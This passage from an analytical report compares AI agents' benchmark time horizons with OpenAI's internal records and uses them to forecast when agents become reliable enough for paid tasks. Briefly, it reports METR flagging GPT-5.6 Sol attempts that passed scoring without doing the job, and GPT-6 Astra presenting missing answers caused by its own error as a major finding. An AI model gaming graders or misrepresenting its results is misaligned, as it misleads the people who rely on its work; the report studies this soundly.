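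A second comparison uses the best model available anywhere on 1 September. Naam gives it an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the first comparison uses the same internal figures, the matched METR horizons are between 6 and 7 hours.

#### How firm the internal horizon is

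The 12 minutes are plausible, given OpenAI's data. A logistic curve through the two October success rates, with each rate placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), has a slope of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. But both rates are far below 80%, so this 80% horizon is an extrapolation, and small changes in the data change it substantially.

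| Assumption about October | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Rates as OpenAI gives them | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |
| Rate for 4 to 8 hours is 32%, not 35% | 2 h 21 min | 28 min |
| Rate for 4 to 8 hours is 38%, not 35% | 2 h 1 min | 7 min |
| 10% of tasks can never count as unaided successes | 3 h 1 min | 26 min |
| 20% of tasks can never count as unaided successes | 4 h 8 min | 44 min |

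The last two rows address the objection that some real tasks are impossible, one of three that Naam answers in an addendum. They give the horizons on the remaining tasks. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use data that it can't open. As with faulty benchmark tasks, the 80% horizon on the full set of tasks in the last row would be zero. But even if one task in five were impossible, removing those tasks would make the horizon only 2.7 times as long, a small part of the 33-fold gap.

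The human times differ too. METR's come mostly from people who were new to the task, while a classifier's estimate for OpenAI's work may be for someone who knows the company's code. If so, the same job would count as longer on METR's scale. ErnestScribbler considered an error that moves horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size, combined with the impossible tasks, could reduce the ratio from 33 to about 5, but only if both effects were near the high end of what is reasonable.

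The ratio also makes the difference in performance look larger than it is. When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in success rate changes the horizon by a large factor. Both internal horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates barely change with task length. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a gain of a few percentage points could multiply its 80% horizon.

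#### How firm the extrapolated horizon is

The 26.7-hour figure looks too high. The longest 80% horizon on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 chart is 3 hours 6 minutes, for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview from about April 2026. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have to double every 1.6 months, more than twice as fast as the 3.6 months Faisal estimates. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would be about 8 hours in September, and its ratio to OpenAI's horizon would be about 40 instead of 133.

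The matched comparison's figure of 6 to 7 hours is easier to defend. It is close to the 80% horizon of about seven hours that GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon would imply, although that conversion is untested.

Another objection in Naam's addendum is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. Its scores come from benchmarks, so a horizon calculated from them describes performance on benchmark tasks, and any error in the fitted relationship grows as that relationship is extended past the models METR has measured. A third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could affect the comparison with the best model from any company, but it can't explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because they compare OpenAI's and Google's models with estimates for those same models.

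Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The two-band calculation also shows slow growth in the 80% horizon, but faster growth in the 50% horizon. In March, the rates of 23 and 13 percent correspond to a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. By October, the 50% horizon had grown 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.3-fold. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced a 3.9-fold increase. By the 50% measure, agents therefore improved somewhat more slowly on OpenAI's real work than on benchmarks. The much slower growth at 80% may be real, but it depends on the same fragile extrapolation.

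#### Whether "no intervention" is a stricter test

METR's agents also work without human help, so OpenAI's rule is not stricter in that respect. But METR writes complete instructions for each task before the agent starts, while a researcher's request often leaves things out. The researcher may step in to add a detail or change the goal, or may lose patience with an agent that would have finished anyway. Any of these could keep a task from counting as an unaided success. If people interrupted one in five tasks for such reasons, regardless of the tasks' length, the effect on the horizon would be the same as in the last row of the table.

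OpenAI's test may be more lenient about whether the work is correct. METR's scoring programs run the same checks every time, while OpenAI's classifier infers the outcome from the available evidence. If a researcher accepts faulty code without noticing, the record may look like a success. "No intervention" is probably a stricter test than METR's for loosely specified work, but weaker at catching subtle errors.

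### Passing a program's tests and producing usable work

The largest difference may be what METR's scoring programs leave out. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested this on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the original programmer's tests, and its code passed all of those tests 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 points.

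METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that a maintainer could not add any of them to the project as they stood, including the four that had passed the tests. All four had inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or similar rules, and one had a fault in its main function.

Four attempts are too few to establish a rate. Even if maintainers would accept half of all passing code, all four passing attempts would be unacceptable about one time in 16. METR's later finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of agents' passing code is a better guide. These projects have unusually high standards, and a small company might use code that their maintainers would reject. In the simulated office workdays described earlier, most of the strongest agents' failures had also passed every technical check.

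A rejection rate of one half would be enough to explain the gap between METR's horizons and OpenAI's record. The next table shows predicted success at the middle of each OpenAI band, based on two benchmark horizons and the usual ratio of 5.5 between the 50% and 80% horizons. One is METR's published 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other is the 80% horizon of 6.6 hours from Naam's matched comparison. The table then shows each prediction halved to reflect that rejection rate.

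| Estimate | 2 to 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's METR horizon | 76% | 64% |
| Naam's extrapolated horizon | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, half of passing work rejected | 38% | 32% |
| Naam's horizon, half of passing work rejected | 44% | 41% |
| OpenAI's October record | 46% | 35% |

The match is close, but it doesn't prove that quality standards cause the gap. Impossible tasks, interruptions and different human times would also lower OpenAI's figures, and if all of them applied fully, the predictions would fall below what OpenAI observed. The rejection rate also comes from different software and older models. The calculation does show that METR's horizons and OpenAI's record can both be roughly right. It also explains why Naam's ratio is so large at 80 percent, since an agent whose work people reject half the time can't reach 80 percent success on tasks of any length.

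On tasks of two to four hours, Naam's extrapolated horizon predicts one failure in nine, but OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on more than half. This difference is serious for an employer who needs finished work.

#### The same problem inside a benchmark

The definition of success can move a horizon by a similar amount even when a program does all the grading. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it flagged some attempts for suspicious behaviour. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that treating those attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

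The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same model and the same attempts. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. The standard method is the right choice for an employer, because an agent that satisfies a scoring program without doing the job is of no use to them. But how often an agent does this depends on prompts, task wording and the surrounding software, so the rate may be quite different in a customer's office.

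#### When a failed attempt is still useful

The break-even formula assumes that a person redoes failed work from scratch, but repairing it is often quicker. METR estimated that the 15 attempts it reviewed would take an average of 42 minutes to bring up to standard, and that the four that had passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes. The original work had taken 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes. An agent with a success rate of zero might therefore save 36 minutes per task, minus the time spent reading and judging its code. If that review took 27 percent of the human time, as in OpenAI's GDPval study, the saving would be about 15 minutes.

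This estimate is rough and probably optimistic. METR's staff guessed the repair times by comparing the agent's code with the maintainer's, without making the repairs. The tasks came from projects in METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down. Writing prompts, waiting, and finding out what was wrong apparently took at least as much time as the drafts saved. Timing real repairs would give an employer a better estimate of the savings.

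### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, in five categories that included graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Graders, rather than automatic checks, scored each result using a rubric that listed what Epoch would expect from a person doing the same job. A score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely automate the task.

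The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. No model met the employee standard, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer, and it then presented those missing answers as a major finding. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

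An agent's average rubric score can differ from its success rate. An agent that meets every rubric item on 65 percent of its tasks and none on the rest averages 65 percent and completes 65 percent of its tasks. An agent that meets 65 percent of the items on every task has the same average but completes none of them. Epoch's results are closer to the second case.

Suppose a task has ten essential items and the agent has the same independent chance of meeting each. At 65 percent per item, it completes 1.3 percent of tasks. It needs 93 percent per item to complete half of them, and 98 percent to complete 80 percent. The rubric average could therefore rise steadily for a long time with little effect on the amount of finished work, and then a few more points would make a large difference. In reality, an agent that misses one item is likely to miss related ones, so complete successes are more common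 than this calculation implies. But the last items may also be the hardest. For example, Hong and colleagues note that models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task was sensible for a test of what agents can't yet do, but it means that the finding of no usable results partly reflects which tasks remained. Estimating the share of Epoch's whole workload that agents can do would require putting the chart task back and weighting every task by the time staff spend on it.

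METR's task suite has a similar bias. METR (2026) explains that its researchers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. An employer's work isn't selected this way, so it includes many jobs that agents have long been able to do reliably, as well as jobs that need a kind of judgment no benchmark tests.

In Epoch's tests, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. METR found the same pattern in its November tests. Newsroom America attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. This method has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

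### Freelance work and the price of a task

Freelance projects come closest to ordinary paid work, because a client has already set a price and a standard. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields. In early results quoted in a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent automated 2.5 percent of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7 percent. About 46 percent of the failures were below professional standard, and about 36 percent were incomplete or malformed. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these percentages describe a much weaker generation of agents and are too old to guide a decision in late 2026. The same kinds of failure are still worth checking for, since testing only whether the main function works would miss several of them.

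Results on freelance work also cast doubt on using a job's length alone to predict success. SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software jobs, lists what each client paid, which should roughly indicate how many hours the job took. But METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on it, for reasons that remain unclear. Price may be a poor measure of time, since a client may pay more for an urgent repair than for a long routine one. Or jobs of the same length may differ so much in difficulty that length is a poor guide to success. Either way, the cheap jobs may not be the easy ones for an agent. An employer can choose more safely by testing the agent on a sample of each kind of work and having the people who would use the results grade them.

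## Turning a reliability threshold into a forecast date

If today's agents are too unreliable for a job, the trend in time horizons can be used to estimate roughly how long an employer will have to wait. For a given job, a higher required success rate means a shorter starting horizon, so the horizon must double more times before agents are good enough.

### The delay rule

Suppose a task takes a person time T, and the best agent's horizon at the required success rate is now h. The horizon has to double log2(T/h) times to reach T. If each doubling takes time D, then

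wait = D × log2(T/h)

The wait at 50 percent success uses the same formula with the longer 50% horizon. Subtracting it from the wait at the required rate removes T and leaves

delay = D × log2(50% horizon / horizon at the required rate)

The delay is therefore the same for a one-hour task as for a month-long one, as long as the two horizons double at the same pace. METR expects the pace to be roughly the same at all success rates.

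GPT-5's original 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. The 80% horizon must therefore double about 2.5 times (log2 of 5.5) to reach the same task length. That takes 9 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or 17 months at METR's original estimate of seven months. The table extends the calculation to higher success rates, using the logistic curve with GPT-5's slope of 0.815.

| Required success rate | 50% horizon divided by horizon at this rate | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
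|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.5 | 2.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| 90% | 15 | 3.9 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 95% | 37 | 5.2 | 19 months | 36 months |
| 99% | 281 | 8.1 | 29 months | 57 months |

If the ratio is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by only one doubling time. The constant-hazard and Weibull curves give 99% horizons for GPT-5 that differ about sixfold, but at 3.6 months per doubling the resulting delays are 22 and 31 months. Moss argued that 80% horizons are ten times too long, but found that this had a surprisingly limited effect on forecast dates. At the same doubling time, correcting for it adds 3.3 doublings, or 12 months.

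The delay can be much longer when agents' success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that, by the end of 2026, agents will have 50% horizons of years to decades, but 90% horizons more like hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If the two horizons were five work-years and two working days, they would differ by a factor of 625, and the delay from 50% to 90% would be 9.3 doublings instead of the 3.9 in the table.

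### When horizons grow at different or changing speeds

If the horizon at the higher success rate grows more slowly, the delay does depend on the length of the task. Writing D50 for the doubling time at 50 percent, Dq for the doubling time at the required rate and hq for the current horizon at that rate, the delay becomes

delay = D50 × log2(50% horizon / hq) + (Dq − D50) × log2(T/hq)

The added term is the extra time per doubling multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. Suppose GPT-5's successors double their 50% horizon every 3.6 months but their 80% horizon only every 4.5 months. The delay between reaching 50% and 80% success then grows from 9 months to 12 for a four-hour task, and from 9 months to 17 for a task that takes a person a month of work (167 hours). A fairly small difference in growth rates can therefore nearly double the delay for long tasks, even if the difference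 is hard to see in a year or two of data.

Accelerating growth shortens the delay that a higher reliability threshold adds. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. GPT-5's 50% horizon would reach a work-month after 6.2 doublings, and by then a doubling would take only 1.9 months. The 80% horizon would reach a work-month 2.5 doublings later, which would take about 4 months, compared with 9 if every doubling took 3.6 months. The 99% horizon would get there 8.1 doublings after the 50% horizon, which would take 11 months instead of 29.

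### A projection for month-long software tasks

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) studies whether organisations will use coding agents to build software that they now buy. Its October 2026 projection shows the effect of the threshold. The paper fits straight lines to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons in METR's data, then extends them to tasks of a week, a month and a year. One fit starts in 2023 and gives a 50% horizon that doubles every 129 days, or about 4.2 months. The other starts in 2019 and includes the slower growth of the early years.

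| Task length and success rate | Fit from 2023 | Fit from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours), 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work-month (167 hours), 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Work-month (167 hours), 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours), 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

In the faster fit, requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent delays the forecast date for month-long tasks by 12 months. The delay rule gives nearly the same answer. On METR's larger suite, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon is 6.7 times its 80 percent horizon. That gap is 2.7 doublings, or a little under 12 months at the faster fit's pace.

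In the slower fit, the delay is 21 months. The dates in the table imply that the 50% horizon doubles about every 5.8 months and the 80% horizon about every 6.7 months. If both horizons grew at the same rate, the delay would be about 16 months, so the small difference in growth rates accounts for the other five.

The newest model in the data for both trend fits was released in April 2026. Malo and colleagues left it out of the fits because its estimated 50% horizon is 17.4 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. They looked at newer models' scores on other benchmarks, but those scores can't extend the trend lines because they aren't measured in hours of human work.

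Later evidence favours the faster fit. According to press reports on tests published in November by Kinniment and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks about a work-week long. That is slightly ahead of the faster fit's date and more than a year ahead of the slower one's, though the comparison is loose because the tests used a different set of tasks. Starting from the omitted April model also gives an earlier date. Its 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, 5.7 doublings short of a work-month. At 129 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a work-month in spring 2028 rather than the projected September.

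The faster fit gives a date of September 2027, and Malo and colleagues put a range of April 2027 to February 2028 around it. They calculated the range by repeatedly resampling the models, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about METR's tasks or for changes in the trend. Past changes in the trend have been large. When they fitted a line only to models released before February 2025, all eight later leading models exceeded it, and the median one had a 50% horizon 3.6 times as long as predicted. That is an error of 1.8 doublings, not much smaller than the 2.5 doublings that separate the 50% and 80% horizons.

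Forecasts based on judgment have also been too conservative. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative.

### The success rate in the AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecasts built on time horizons concern a single occupation, programming inside an AI company. The group now called the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario, estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but 30 times faster and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

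One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods adds up the time needed to pass a series of milestones. To pass the time-horizon milestone, an agent must complete software projects that take a person about a month, with 80 percent reliability and at human cost and speed. These projects come with clear instructions and tests. They chose a month because it felt about right for the shorter end of difficult coding projects. Later milestones add larger codebases, vaguer instructions, several connected projects and the specialised work of AI companies.

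They chose 80 percent mainly because of how uneven AI abilities are, rather than because of the consequences of errors. They argue that if an AI's abilities were as evenly spread as those of a company's researchers, a success rate slightly below 50 percent would be enough. Current AI systems are more uneven. A system that does 40 percent of tasks within a person's time and budget might reach only 45 to 50 percent with ten times as much of both, leaving the rest out of reach. They thought the threshold for such systems might need to be above 90 percent. They settled on 80 because they expected a superhuman coder to have fewer weak spots, and because METR publishes 80 percent horizons.

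The threshold therefore measures how much of an occupation an agent can cover. Whether handing over one kind of task saves money depends on that task's break-even reliability, so an employer can't use the forecast's 80 percent to decide if an agent should handle payments or medical summaries.

The other method extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon required is 1.5 months of work, while Lifland's is 10 years. Lifland thinks a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but sets the estimate higher to allow for METR's tasks being easier than real work and its human testers being slower than the best people with strong incentives.

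Ten work-years is 80 times as long as 1.5 work-months, a difference of 6.3 doublings. At Lifland and Jurkovic's median doubling time of 4.5 months, this disagreement shifts the forecast date by 28 months. Lowering the required success rate from 80 to 50 percent would bring the date forward by only about 10 months, using the fivefold ratio they took from METR. They left uncertainty about the success rate out of their model partly because changing the rate has the same effect as changing the required horizon.

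### The AI Futures Model and its changing threshold

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the earlier forecast. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, a system that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The model assigns this milestone an 80% time horizon, then estimates when AI will reach it. The estimate accounts for changes in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development, which a plain trend line does not.

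The required horizon is a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, asked in the post: "is a 1 month 80% horizon enough? Or do we need 100 years?" A 100-year horizon is about 1,200 times as long as a one-month horizon, a difference of 10.2 doublings, which would take nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling.

Kokotajlo lowered the requirement from three years to one year in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This removes 1.6 doublings, which by the delay rule brings the date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so most of the shift must come from faster progress and other changes.

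By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had stopped relying on time horizons alone, explaining that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to a forecast of spring 2028.

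This threshold is easier to work with because reasonable disagreement about it changes the date much less. If an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 32 instead of 20, as the full model's median suggests, the date moves by about three and a half months. But uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo estimates it at 2, while METR's second developer trial found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of about 4. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date to the other two.

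### The 2025 trajectory and measured 80% horizons

The next table compares later measurements from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite with an extrapolation from Lifland and Jurkovic's starting point and median doubling time. The extrapolation starts with a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 and doubles it every 4.5 months, with no acceleration.

| Model and date | 80% horizon on the 2025 path | Measured 80% horizon |
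|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 32 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 51 min | 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early), April 2026 | 1 h 51 min | 3 h 6 min |

Measured horizons were somewhat behind the path in the winter of 2025–26 and well ahead of it by April. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project attributed 0.6 years of the delay in its new forecast to 80% horizons growing more slowly than its earlier parameters implied. It noted at the time that this left out Opus 4.5's strong result at 50%. A few months later, one model's result reversed that conclusion, so a single quarter's 80% figures can support only weak conclusions.

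The scenario assumed faster growth than this path. By Naam's ratios, the scenario's time horizon was 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon, while the one extrapolated from METR's data was 33 times as long. The scenario was therefore about 3.4 times above the benchmark trend, or 1.8 doublings ahead. At 3.6 months per doubling, the benchmark trend was six or seven months behind the scenario, and OpenAI's record of real work was 6.8 doublings, or about two years, behind it.

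*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reached a similar view of the scenario's pace by counting more kinds of evidence. It estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. The August update gives a range of 70 to 90 percent and says that at 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

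### How much the shape of growth matters

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last. People who can complete a one-month project can usually complete a two-month one, and an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon relative to them. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

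That 22-year range is 15 to 30 times as large as the delay from 50 to 80 percent success, and almost five times the 57-month delay from 50 to 99 percent at the slower doubling time. But Kwa's range covers extreme settings. With Kokotajlo's other parameters from December 2025, switching to plain exponential growth delayed the date by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months brought it forward to 2030.

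These forecasts depend heavily on the shape of growth because the required horizons are so long. The next table starts from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 and assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month | 18 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| 1 work-year | 25 months | 37 months | 57 months |
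| 100 work-years | 33 months | 64 months | 143 months |

The choice of shape changes the wait by less than a year for month-long tasks, but by more than nine years for a horizon of 100 years. Most paid tasks take hours or days, so an employer can largely ignore this dispute and focus on the required success rate and the current doubling time.

Moss found that four growth curves fit METR's existing data equally well but lead to different forecasts. If the doubling time stays constant, AI agents are forecast to reach a time horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. Under one kind of accelerating growth, the forecast is between July 2028 and March 2032.

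Kwa avoided the problem by building a smaller model that doesn't use time horizons. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It estimates the share of AI research work that AI can do as computing power and software improve. The 99 percent in the title is the share of tasks automated, not a success rate. Kwa considers the model conservative because it deliberately excludes accelerating growth in capability. However, its inputs are educated guesses from early 2026.

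### The November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

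Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 percent.

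None of the simple methods listed for the new forecast uses a required time horizon. Extending trends in AI's research judgment, the speed-up that staff report, and the share of Anthropic's work that AI does gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027.

The forecast depends heavily on one company, Anthropic, which redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. But Google reported no significant acceleration of its own research in October. Doubling times may be about to fall again, which matters to employers because halving them would halve every delay in the first table of this section.

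### One task from start to finish

For example, a software developer at an insurance company might write programs to move customer records from old databases into a new one. Each program takes the developer about four hours and costs $240. An agent's attempt costs $15, including the time spent writing its instructions, and a colleague's review costs $30. The review catches 70 percent of faulty programs. A missed fault corrupts customers' bills and costs $8,000 to fix. The developer makes such a mistake in 1 percent of programs, which adds an expected $80 to the cost of each one.

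With the version of the break-even formula in which people also make mistakes when they redo work, the required success rate is

1 − (240 + 80 − 15 − 30) / (0.7 × 320 + 0.3 × 8,000) = 1 − 275/2,624

or 89.5 percent. Rounding this to 90 percent makes the rest of the calculation simpler.

The most recent 80% horizon on METR's older suite is 3 hours 6 minutes, for the early Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With a slope of 0.815, the 90% horizon is shorter by a factor of (9/4)^(1/0.815), or 2.7, so it is 1 hour 9 minutes. Reaching a 90% horizon of four hours takes 1.8 doublings, or 6 to 13 months from April. As a check, GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours converts to a 90% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, close to the 3 hours expected for September at the faster doubling time.

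This could be too optimistic for two reasons. First, the developer knows the company's databases, while METR times people who are new to a task. If the four-hour task would take a newcomer eight hours, METR would count it as eight, and agents would need one more doubling to reach it. The second and larger problem is that agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. The curve through OpenAI's October success rates has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and a slope of 0.66, so its 90% horizon is just under 5 minutes. A four-hour task is 5.7 doublings from there.

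| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark, counted as 4 hours | 1.8 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
| METR's benchmark, counted as 8 hours | 2.8 | February 2027 | November 2027 |
| OpenAI's record of real work, 4 hours | 5.7 | June 2028 | Early 2030 |

A reasonable range for this task is early 2027 to early 2030, with 2028 as a central guess. The later dates rely on a long extrapolation, since OpenAI's measured rates are only 35 and 46 percent. They may also be too late for this job, because moving records is better specified than most research. But longer horizons may not be enough, because if colleagues reject even 15 percent of otherwise working programs for poor quality, no agent can reach 90 percent at any task length until that share falls.

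The main uncertainty is which starting point fits the company's work, because the choice moves the date by 20 months or more. The company can reduce this uncertainty by testing a current agent on some of its own past migrations. The doubling time matters almost as much when the starting point is low, but the company can't change it.

The company can lower the reliability it needs by improving its review. If it writes a program that compares customers' balances before and after each move, and review then catches 90 percent of faults for the same $30, the required success rate falls to 75 percent. On METR's scale, the April 2026 model was already good enough for a four-hour task at that rate. Starting from OpenAI's record, the dates become October 2027 and September 2028, 9 to 17 months earlier than with the weaker review.

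### When employers adopt agents

These are dates when some agent could do the job at an acceptable success rate, but employers may start using agents for it much later. To be 95 percent confident that its agent succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, the insurance company needs to see 29 successful migrations in a row. At four migrations a month, that takes more than seven months, and a single failure makes the trial longer. By then a new model may have replaced the one being tested.

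An agent that can do a task may also not yet be available or affordable. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI companies have their best models about a month before the public does. They added four months for a capable system to become as fast and cheap as their definition requires. Employers then have to connect the agent to their own systems, train reviewers and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

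Adoption can also come before the forecast date. OpenAI's researchers already give agents tasks that the agents complete less than half the time, because the researchers can check the results and recover from failures. A company that underestimates the harm from missed errors may start using agents too early.

Malo and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of date and say their projections do not forecast when customers will stop buying software. One of their examples is the Craft suite, an open-source project whose contributors used coding agents to produce 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. The applications imitate products such as Photoshop and Excel, but their median readiness for real work is only 50 percent, according to the project's own plans. A company replacing a product with one of them would still have to test it, move its files, keep it secure and repair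 it for years.

Spending data show no broad move away from bought software so far. Packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. The in-house figure may miss some of the change, because the statistics value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, and agents let the same developers build more. In a May and June 2026 survey of organisations by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying software, or an added feature, because coding agents let it build the same thing in-house. In a separate survey of developers who build software in-house, 18.6 percent said they were replacing a paid supplier. Malo and colleagues propose repeating that question by 2028 to see whether the share has risen.
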